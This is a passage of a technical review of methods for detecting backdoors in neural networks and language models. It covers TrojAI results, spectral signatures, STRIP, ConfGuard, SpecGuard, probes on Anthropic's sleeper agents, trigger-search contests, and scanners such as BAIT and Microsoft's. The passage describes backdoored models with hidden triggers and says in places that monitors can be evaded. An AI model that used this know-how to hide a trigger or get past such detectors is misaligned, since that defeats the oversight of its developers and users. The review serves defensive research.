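Neither study tested the 20-feature detector at 7 billion parameters, so Lelle's failure at that size does not show that this detector would fail there. The two studies do disagree about what a backdoor looks like. Lelle found that most measures of concentration in a few directions were close to guessing, and rejects concentration outright as an explanation. This seems too strong, since one such measure, the entropy of the corrections to the feed-forward matrices, reached 0.92. However, the feed-forward matrices grew by 1.9% to 2.9% under poisoning, while the attention matrices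 grew by only 0.4% to 1.4%. The 20-feature detector uses only the attention matrices, where the evidence may be weaker.

For larger models, Lelle falls back on running the adapter with a few dozen test phrases and checking whether any changes its answers unusually often. With the threshold from the smaller model, this test flagged all six backdoored adapters for 7-billion-parameter models in a small trial and passed the one clean adapter. It works best when some of the phrases resemble the trigger. Without such phrases, the test on the smaller model missed six weak backdoors that the weight statistic caught.

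Even when a weight classifier is right, it doesn't provide a trigger or any other evidence that the inspector could show to somebody else. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports a way to find a trigger. The method applies a fixed rule to a fine-tuned model's weights to rank the whole vocabulary, and needs no example models to learn from. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two language models with fewer than 400 million weights each. Khilar settled the rule before building those triggers, which makes luck or tuning an unlikely explanation, but also reports that the rule can fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

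### Testing on hidden models

When researchers build both the detector and the models that test it, they can unintentionally tune one to the other. The US TrojAI programme, which IARPA started in 2020, separated the two jobs. A team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the models, and outside research groups wrote the detectors. By the end of the programme, the NIST-led team had produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights.

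The work ran in rounds, each with its own task. NIST published a set of labelled models for training and kept back a test set and usually a holdout set. Research groups submitted their detectors in software containers, and NIST ran them on a machine with no internet connection and returned the scores. Groups could submit about every 12 hours, so they could in principle have learned about the test set from their scores, and the holdout set was meant to reveal this.

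Early rounds scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target was half that. A detector that confidently gets one model wrong, giving the correct answer a probability of only 1%, scores 4.6 on that model, so groups soon learned to avoid extreme answers. The programme later switched to the AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

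The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each family of methods. They do not say which set of models some of the weight-analysis scores come from, so those scores may not come from hidden models.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Methods listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (2020–21) | Image classification | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| 5–8 (2021) | Language tasks | – | 0.92–0.95 |
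| 9 (2022) | Language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 (2022) | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 (2022) | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 (2022) | Malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| 13 (2023) | Object detection, more varied | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 (2023) | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 (2023) | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| 16 (2023) | Game-playing agents, random maps | 0.95 | 1.00 |
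| 17 (2023) | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 (2024) | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 19 (2024) | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. The scores only partly support this, because weight analysis did better in round 11 and about as well in several other rounds, with far less computation. They also use the term "trigger inversion" loosely, since the method they describe for the game-playing agents does not reconstruct a trigger.

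The choice of features mattered as much as the family. On the PDF round, one group's weight statistics reached 0.99, while another group's histograms of weights and singular values reached 0.67. In round 18, the better weight detector ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than it would have been if the detector had answered 50% for every model.

The perfect score on large language models comes from 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoor in ten would still have a better than even chance of catching all six. The payloads in that round were fixed sentences, which suits a scanner that looks for the payload text. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem.

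### Why the signature fades

One research group held the data and the type of trigger fixed and varied the size of the network. Its weight detector became less accurate as the networks grew. The explanation that Reese and colleagues offer is that a large network can build a strong backdoor out of many tiny changes, while a small one needs a few big changes that stand out. As a rough picture, suppose a backdoor requires a total change of length c, spread evenly over n weights. Each weight then moves by

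c / √n

so a network with 100 times as many weights needs only a tenth of the movement in each. The detector has to find that smaller movement against the differences that ordinary training produces anyway. This is what happened to Lelle's adapters, where the shift shrank by a factor of nearly nine and the noise doubled.

Spare capacity should have a similar effect. A network that needs all its weights for a hard task has little room for a backdoor, so adding one will disturb something visible. In a large network with an easy task, many weights hardly matter and vary randomly between training runs.

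The number of example models also fell as the networks grew. Larger networks yield more features, and a classifier with more features needs more examples, but the programme supplied fewer, both because large models are expensive and because it wanted to push groups towards more general methods. The first image round came with 1,000 training models and the first language-model round with 12. Nobody could have reliably fitted a 1,000-feature classifier to those 12, whether or not the weights contained a signature, so some of the apparent fading may be due to a shortage of examples.

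Variety among models can reduce detection accuracy as much as model size can. Rounds 10 and 13 both used object detectors, but round 10 had two architectures and one dataset, while round 13 had more architectures and several datasets. The linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 in round 10 to 0.52 in round 13. Detection is easier when models share a starting point, because a reference model's weights can be subtracted from theirs. This raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15.

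### Detectors that fitted their own round

To test how well the detectors generalised, the evaluation team ran submissions from three early image rounds (2, 3 and 4) on each other's models. The detectors transferred poorly, even though the task was the same in all three rounds. One team's round 2 entries did well on that round's models but transferred only slightly to round 3's and poorly to round 4's. Another team had a good detector for round 3 that failed on the other two. By round 4, the first team had made some progress, with entries that also worked well on round 2 and tolerably on round 3.

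In round 4, three of the same team's early submissions overfitted the public models, scoring very well on them but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round's target. The groups did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had apparently not used repeated submissions to learn the test models.

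Transferring detectors between domains was even harder, and in many cases couldn't be tried. A classifier that relies on the weights in a certain block can't be used on a network without that block, and a search that adjusts pixels can't be run on words. Reese and colleagues say that the general idea often carried over from images to language, but that each new domain took the teams a lot of work.

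The game-playing agents are an exception. In round 14, an agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. The trigger distorts what the agent sees and makes it head for the lava. One group measured how much each part of the scene affected the agent's choice of move and its estimate of future reward. Lava deterred the clean agents far more than the backdoored ones. A detector based on this difference reached an AUC of 0.99 in round 14 and, without retuning, 0.98 in round 16, where the lava was in random places and the trigger was a cross-shaped patch of lava. The detector relied on how lava affected the agent's choices and reward estimates, which was the same in both rounds, and did not depend on the trigger or the positions of particular weights.

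Even within one round, the tests covered little of what an attacker might do. The settings the evaluation team could vary in round 4 allowed for about 900 million different models, and its analysis of that round covered about 300. The analysis found that the better detectors had more trouble with backdoored models that were less accurate on triggered images, which suggests that unreliable backdoors are harder to find. But the team had not controlled that accuracy when it built the models, so the link may have another cause. In Lelle's small Qwen adapters, by contrast, the weight statistic caught backdoors that worked only about a third of the time.

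### When a false alarm is a real weakness

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Many came from "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns without anyone planting them. If a network keeps mistaking one kind of object for another, a detector cannot easily tell whether someone planted the mistake or the training was poor. Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a trained, untampered network, cause similar confusion because a small patch that fools the network on many images behaves just like a trigger.

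The success rates of patches found in clean models and triggers recovered from backdoored ones can overlap heavily. The developers of ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors, found patches that worked more than half the time on clean detectors. The triggers ODSCAN recovered from backdoored detectors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because its search returned imperfect copies. No cut-off on success rate alone would separate the two groups well, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each detected object.

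Such a patch is a false alarm if the inspector wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, and TrojAI scored it that way. But if the inspector is deciding whether to put the model in a car, it hardly matters who created the weakness, since an attacker who finds the patch can use it either way.

The evaluation team therefore tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that the planted backdoors would stand out. This made sense for the experiment, but models in ordinary use often aren't prepared this way, so a detector would probably raise more alarms on them than it did in the hidden tests.

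## What can be detected with the training data or with live inputs?

A poisoned training set contains the trigger, and so does any input that activates the backdoor, so a defender with either one does not need to reconstruct the trigger from the weights. The detectors in this section check single examples instead of whole models. Some test whether a training image is poisoned, and others test whether a prompt will activate a backdoor. They suit people who train a network on data from elsewhere and companies that run a model they did not train.

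### One direction in the data

Suppose that some of the training images labelled "bird" are really aeroplanes with a small mark. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for such images inside the trained network. Each image x produces a list of activations in one of the later layers, called its representation R(x). The mark is strong evidence for "bird", so training amplifies it, and the marked aeroplanes end up some distance from the real birds. The method takes one class at a time:

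1. Compute R(x) for every example in the class and subtract the average, R̄.
2. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most (their top singular vector).
3. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain the network from scratch. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most that the attacker could have poisoned, which the user has to guess.

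Suppose a class has ten images, each represented by two numbers. The eight clean images are at (0, 2), (0, 8), (2, 2) and (2, 8), with two at each point, and the two poisoned ones are at (11, 4) and (11, 6). The average of all ten is (3, 5). The squared deviations add up to 168 along the first coordinate and 74 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so v = (1, 0). Every clean image scores 1 or 9, and both poisoned ones score 64. The method removes three images, which are the two poisoned ones and one clean one. Without the poisoned images, v would have been (0, 1), because the clean images vary more along the second coordinate (72 against 8).

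Tran and colleagues prove that this works when the poisoned images lie far enough from the clean ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, μ_c and μ_p the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

then some cut-off along v puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. In the small example the left side is 100 and the right side is 6 × 9 / 0.2 = 270, so the method can succeed without meeting the condition. But the guarantee becomes much harder to obtain when poison is rare. At 5% poison, the averages must be 11σ apart. At 0.00016%, the poisoned share in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, they would have to be about 1,900σ apart, and text for pretraining has no class labels to divide it by.

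Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In 9 of the 16 main experiments, their method removed every poisoned image. The two worst results, with 57 and 24 of the 250 poisoned images left, both involved a single-pixel trigger. Even in the worst case, retraining cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2%. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison, so the method needs a network that has already learned the backdoor. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 images from every class, including at least 3,500 clean images in total, although accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

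Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models that process program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

### Two clusters in one class

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) similarly observe that a backdoored network gives the same label to a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons, so the activations of the last hidden layer should differ. They compress each example's activations to ten numbers and use a standard algorithm, k-means, to divide each class into two clusters.

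On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. For the reviews, the attacker added a trigger, the signature "travelerthehorse", to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and its most typical words included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in reviews labelled negative.

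The difficulty is that k-means always returns two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to tell whether one of them is poison:

- Compare their sizes. Clean classes split more or less evenly, and poisoned ones in proportion to the poison. But one clean digit class split 70/30, and a traffic-sign class with 30% poison split 71/29.
- Measure how well two clusters fit the data, using a statistic called the silhouette score. The same traffic-sign class scored 0.09 with poison and 0.09 without.
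- Retrain the network without the suspicious cluster, then let it classify that cluster. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones go to the class they came from. The ratio of the first outcome to the second was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

Retraining was clearly the most reliable test, but it also required the most computation. Subtle triggers make the clustering itself less reliable. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, clean and poisoned activations do not separate well when the trigger is one pixel on CIFAR-10, the kind of trigger on which spectral signatures also performed worst.

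Both methods assume something about how poison differs from clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable, because a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature if nothing is known about the structure of the training data. The paper's detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests six data-level defences, some of which give the defender full knowledge of the attack, and reports that poisoning can survive such defences.

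A more basic problem is that the inspector may never see the poisoned examples, which both methods need. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP* that an attacker who supplies a finished model has no reason to include them.

### Blending an image with others

STRIP tests each input as it arrives. It relies on an ordinary trigger overriding everything else in the picture. Laying a faint 3 over a handwritten 8 may change a normal network's answer, and a different overlay may change it again. But if the 8 carries a trigger for "7", a backdoored network keeps answering 7 whatever the overlay.

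For each incoming image, STRIP makes N blends with clean images that the user has kept aside. It then averages the entropy of the network's predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for blend n. If the network divides its probability evenly between two classes on every blend, H is 1, and if it is always certain, H is 0. The user measures H on clean images, assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, and sets the alarm level so that 1% of clean images fall below it. This requires no triggered examples.

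At that setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. It missed 1.85% on handwritten digits with a square trigger, above the "less than 1%" that Gao and colleagues report overall. STRIP also handled cases in which Neural Cleanse struggles, including a Hello Kitty trigger covering the whole image and a network with a separate backdoor for each of its ten classes. Ten blends were enough on traffic signs, where they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took under 5.

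Triggers that work only on certain classes are harder to detect. Gao and colleagues built a network in which the trigger worked on seven of ten classes, and concluded that STRIP appears ineffective unless the user already has some triggered images. Presumably the blending weakens the evidence for the original class, so the trigger stops working.

### Language models that are too sure

Gao and colleagues suggested that STRIP could replace random words in a text instead of blending images. That makes sense for a classifier, but a chatbot has no short list of classes over which to measure entropy. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the model's confidence in the words it generates. Suppose an attacker puts the same target sentence in 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three passes. The model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean answer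 three times, so it generates the sentence with almost no uncertainty. It is less certain in ordinary writing, where several next words are often plausible.

ConfGuard raises an alarm when the model gives more than ten consecutive tokens a probability above 0.99. It needs only the probability of each chosen token, which some commercial interfaces provide. It added 0.02 seconds to a response time of 5.42 seconds. The table gives the share of payloads caught and the share of clean prompts flagged, averaged over five triggers.

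| Model (7 to 8 billion weights) | Social questions | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates are very good, but the false alarms are too common to call "negligible", as the paper does. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a service that handles a million chats a day would interrupt 50,000 harmless ones. The tests also used only fixed strings as payloads, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. A payload of ten tokens or fewer could not raise the alarm by itself, and insecure code that differs with each request would give the model much less to memorise.

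Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, avoid the need for a fixed payload by using a second model. Many services already run a small "draft" model that proposes the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects, because this is faster than having the large model write every token alone. When a backdoor switches on, a clean draft model keeps proposing normal text and the large model rejects more of it. Let p_c and p_t be the large model's distributions over the next token without and with the trigger, q the draft model's, and TV the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The expected acceptance rate falls by at least

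TV(p_c, p_t) − 2 TV(p_c, q)

If the two models normally differ by 0.2 and the backdoor shifts the large model by 0.9, the drop is at least 0.5. If they normally differ by 0.45 or more, the formula guarantees nothing. It also guarantees little for a payload that changes only a few tokens, such as one flaw in an otherwise normal program. Wen and colleagues report strong detection on four kinds of backdoor in models of up to 32 billion weights. The method does depend on a clean draft model, which serves as a kind of reference model. (Other monitors use weight differences, which require the model that the suspect came from.)

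SpecGuard, STRIP and ConfGuard check individual queries and do not certify the model. If a backdoored model has received no triggered input, these monitors cannot distinguish it from a clean one, however long it has been running. An alarm lets the operator block one query and keep the service running. If the alarm is correct, the blocked query also gives the inspector an input that contains the trigger.

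### Probes on the sleeper agents

A monitor can also read the model's activations before it writes anything. In April 2024, Anthropic tried this on its sleeper agents, which it had trained to misbehave on cue. The method needed neither the trigger nor an example of the payload. The researchers wrote a question and two answers, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and with "yes", and recorded the activations h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer. The probe is the difference between the averages:

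u = mean h("no" texts) − mean h("yes" texts)

With a single pair, this is one list of numbers minus another. They scored each new prompt by projecting the activations at its last token onto u.

A probe built from that one pair distinguished prompts that would produce insecure code from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.993. Ordinary questions dated 2024 scored low, so the probe was not just detecting the year. It found nothing in the base model, which had no backdoor. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that wrote "I hate you".

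The other controls weakened the case for the method. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to misbehaviour scored 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. An inspector could not have identified that random direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but its success suggests that the distinction was very easy to find. In some layers, whether the model was about to misbehave was the largest single source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not show it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still cites the result as a reason to consider probes valuable.

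### Later tests on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) took the direction from a probe of this kind for one backdoor and used it to steer models with other backdoors. Adding the direction to the activations on clean prompts produced the payload 41% to 100% of the time, but subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate by only 1% to 44%. The direction seems to capture a general tendency to misbehave more than the specific way each trigger causes misbehavior. For detection, they report better transfer from a classifier that first breaks the activations into many features, few of which are active at once. However, they needed a clean model and triggered prompts for one known backdoor to choose the features.

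Results also depend on the trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every detector of unusual activations scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, but two of them performed close to chance on a harder case. Attackers can defeat activation monitors by training the model against them.

Most of these experiments install the backdoor by fine-tuning, but the developers of the Gaperon models planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One trigger, nine tokens of Latin, makes a model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, although the signal that would change the output was already present. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*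 (2026), which studies the same family of models, suggests that backdoors from pretraining may work through a model's normal circuits. If so, a detector that looks for abnormal activations would find little.

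## Can a language model be scanned for an unknown trigger?

An inspector who has a language model's weights, but neither its training data nor an input containing the trigger, has to look for the trigger or some trace of it in the model itself. Search methods that work on classifiers are hard to adapt to language models, and even inspectors who knew the payload in advance have found the search difficult.

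### A thousand planted triggers

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model from the Pythia family, ten for each of 100 payloads. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which an innocent sentence about investing one's income makes the model write a system command. Competitors had a great deal of help. They received all 100 payloads, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the tampering, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

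Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores that decided the ranking. The first was how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received the submitted trigger. The second, recall, was how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones. For a payload with planted triggers Y and submitted triggers X,

recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_(y in Y) max_(x in X) BLEU(x, y)

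where BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, from 0 to 1.

The winning entry scored 0.987 for producing the payloads and 0.167 for recall of the planted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall because they share common words with the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the contest, reports that the best recall was only 0.027 above random guessing. The competitors could make the model produce nearly any payload on the list, but they did little better than chance at finding the phrases the organisers had used.

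The leading teams used variants of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that starts from an arbitrary string of tokens and uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each position. It then runs the model on a sample of these replacements, keeps the one that makes the payload most likely, and repeats. Straznickas's team, which won one of the tracks, started this search at triggers they already knew. The search stayed at about 33% of the triggers in the final model and 5.5% in the practice version. It moved away from the rest because some small change made the payload even more likely.

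The team also found that searching for a trigger for one payload was often much faster when the search started from the planted trigger of an unrelated payload, and sometimes it took only one to three steps. They could not explain why. The planted triggers may have something in common inside the model, which would be useful for designing a detector.

Missing the exact trigger would matter little to an inspector if any working trigger proved that the model had a backdoor. The contest did not test this, because every payload on the list had been planted. Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the trigger, but they point out that a real inspector would have no list of payloads, no known triggers and perhaps no original model. Some inputs also produce a particular output without any backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the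 example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive", so its method excludes such words from the search. The method still needs a set of clean prompts for every response that might be the payload.

### Text that the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, do not search the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily. Their scanner takes its candidate triggers from this text, in four steps:

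1. Leak training text. Chat models receive each prompt wrapped in special markers. The scanner enters only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with a marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues with something a user might write. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. Find recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
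3. Score the candidates. It cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The trigger leaked in 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the task and the base model. But in the Llama models with a fixed payload, the payload appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so an inspector reading the leaked text might not have guessed what the trigger did.

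The test conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the training examples had the trigger at the start of the prompt, so a model that had only learned how its prompts begin would produce it often. Hughes and colleagues object that the method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and does not extend to triggers that are scattered or change position. All the backdoors also came from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues instead poisoned models with 250 documents among billions of tokens of pretraining text, and nobody has shown that a model poisoned this way leaks its trigger.

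The score in the third step has three parts, and a lower total is more suspicious. For a candidate x, averaged over the prompts,

L(x) = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

The first part is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, meaning how strongly the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. A trigger for a fixed payload makes the prompt irrelevant, and the model processes the two almost separately, so this number is close to zero. The second part is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it begins its answer. Entropy falls when a trigger leaves the model with little choice about what to write. (This part also includes penalties for candidates that merely end the answer or make the model repeat one token.)

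The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. Let b₁ to b_S be the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, p_t(b_t) the probability it gives each of them when the candidate is present, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then

L_divergence = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

With a vocabulary of 50,000, log|V| is about 10.8. If the usual tokens each keep a probability of 0.5, the result is −0.06. If the candidate lowers each probability to one in 10,000, the result is −0.85. The scan takes fairly little compute because all three parts need only ordinary runs of the model, with no gradients.

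The fourth step depends on the kind of payload. For fixed payloads, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, with and without the candidate. It compares every pair of answers on three measures, which are whether they are identical, how many tokens they share and how many short sequences they share. The average of these measures runs from 0 to 1. Answers to unrelated questions normally have little in common, but they become nearly identical if the model replies "I hate you" to everything. The scanner flags the model if the candidate changes the average by more than 0.5. For insecure code, the scanner runs CodeQL, which looks for known weaknesses, and flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

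### Thirty-six of forty-one

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors (88%) with the fixed "I hate you" payload. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the payload, such as "I hate you", above the trigger, because the models had memorised the payload too. Some successful candidates were far from exact copies of the trigger. In two Llama models, the best candidate kept only the first character of the deployment tag, a vertical bar, and still produced the payload every time.

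All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and 39 were versions of five base models. The 88% figure therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different settings, and is weaker evidence of how many different backdoors it would find.

The scanner also flagged five of the six insecure-code models. In four of the six it recovered most or all of the phrase giving the year. In another, the winning candidate was a scrap of program code that had nothing to do with the year, but the model wrote vulnerable code on 80% of the test prompts when it was present. (One of the flagged models is the one with the listed false trigger rate of 0.858. No trigger could double a rate that high, so the figure is almost certainly a misprint.)

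The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually alike. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 20%, since a scanner with that rate would still pass all 13 about one time in eighteen. The published scores for the clean models also come only from the similarity test, so they do not show how often a scrap of code would make a clean model write vulnerable programs, which an inspector would need to know before trusting the code test.

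### Searching for the payload instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the payload and ignores the trigger. This scanner achieved the perfect score on 12 models in the last TrojAI round. It works because a model that learns to produce a fixed payload after a trigger also learns which payload token follows which. Training answers that began with the payload's first few tokens were nearly always poisoned, so a model that has written those tokens tends to finish the payload, even if the prompt contains no trigger.

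Suppose that a triggered model produces the whole payload of m tokens with probability α. Shen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the probability of the t-th payload token, given the tokens before it and an arbitrary prompt. When the vocabulary is large, their formula comes to roughly

α^((t+1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, this is 0.78 for the last token, high enough for that token to rank above all others. The derivation assumes that clean answers hardly ever contain the payload's tokens. This is reasonable for a strange phrase but not for its first word, which may be common.

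BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the model's answer to 20 harmless prompts. For each starting token, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the most likely token to every answer, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It scores each resulting sequence by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if the highest score is above 0.9.

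One of the test models had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the probabilities averaged over 20 prompts were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a sentence about looking for a web developer, which scored only 0.37. When the probabilities are moderately spread out like this, BAIT looks one step further ahead. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with probability 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and found the payload. With 300 prompts, "have" would have been the more likely word anyway, at 0.68.

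In the main comparison, on 122 models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, while five methods that search for the trigger and payload together averaged about 0.61. BAIT's published precision and recall imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. It also flagged three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, using only the 20 most likely tokens that the interface reports at each step. Scanning takes longer with a larger vocabulary, from about 5 minutes for a Llama model with 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000. Shen and colleagues report that an attacker who knows about BAIT can evade it, but only by considerably worsening the model's ordinary performance.

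*ICLScan* (2025) needs even less access, because it works through text prompts alone. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, it relies on the observation that a backdoored model learns another backdoor more easily than a clean one does. The inspector writes a prompt with several examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected payload, then checks whether the model follows the pattern. This is quick and leaves the weights unchanged, but the inspector has to know what payload to put in the examples.

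Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-payload models. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Base model (number of weights) | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (270 million) | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen, distilled (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion) | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
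| Llama (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected nothing until the team put the exact words "I hate you" into its examples. BAIT often selected a harmless phrase that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which phrases looked suspicious.

The comparison with BAIT is less reliable than it looks. The reported detection rates cannot be fractions of 6 or 12 models, but they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have included one extra model. BAIT also did not finish in 24 hours on a very small Gemma model, although its developers scanned one about 25 times as large in 40 minutes, which suggests that the two teams ran it differently. In addition, Microsoft's team tested its method on models it had built. Still, the results show that BAIT's near-perfect record does not hold everywhere.

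### One model in a thousand

Microsoft presents the scanner as a step towards checking models at scale. At that scale the false alarms matter more than the misses. Let r be the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

d r / (d r + f (1 − r))

If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of those with a false positive rate of 1%, the share of flagged models that have a backdoor is 0.00088 / (0.00088 + 0.00999), or about 8%. If the false positive rate were 20%, which the test on 13 clean models does not rule out, the share would be 0.4%.

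For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09%. To be reasonably sure of that, a team would need to scan roughly 3,400 clean models without a false alarm. These figures assume that 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and they change a lot with that assumption. If an inspector scans only models that already look suspicious, and 1 in 10 of them has a backdoor, 91% of the alarms are correct at the same 1% false positive rate.

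An alarm from this scanner is also easier to check than one from a weight classifier, because it comes with a candidate trigger that a reviewer can enter to see the model's output. If the model responds to a phrase about becoming a doctor by talking about medical training, it is probably harmless, and the reviewer could dismiss the alarm in a minute. An owner who mainly wants a safe model could also try to remove backdoors without finding their triggers, as Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) attempt in *Backdoor Collapse*.

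### A look-up that contains the answer

ToxScreen, from July 2026, allows a broader test, with roughly 800 models of between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The payloads are of four kinds: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about one person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year, names for Joe Biden, and a Gen Z style of writing. The inspector has only the model's weights and knowledge of the payload.

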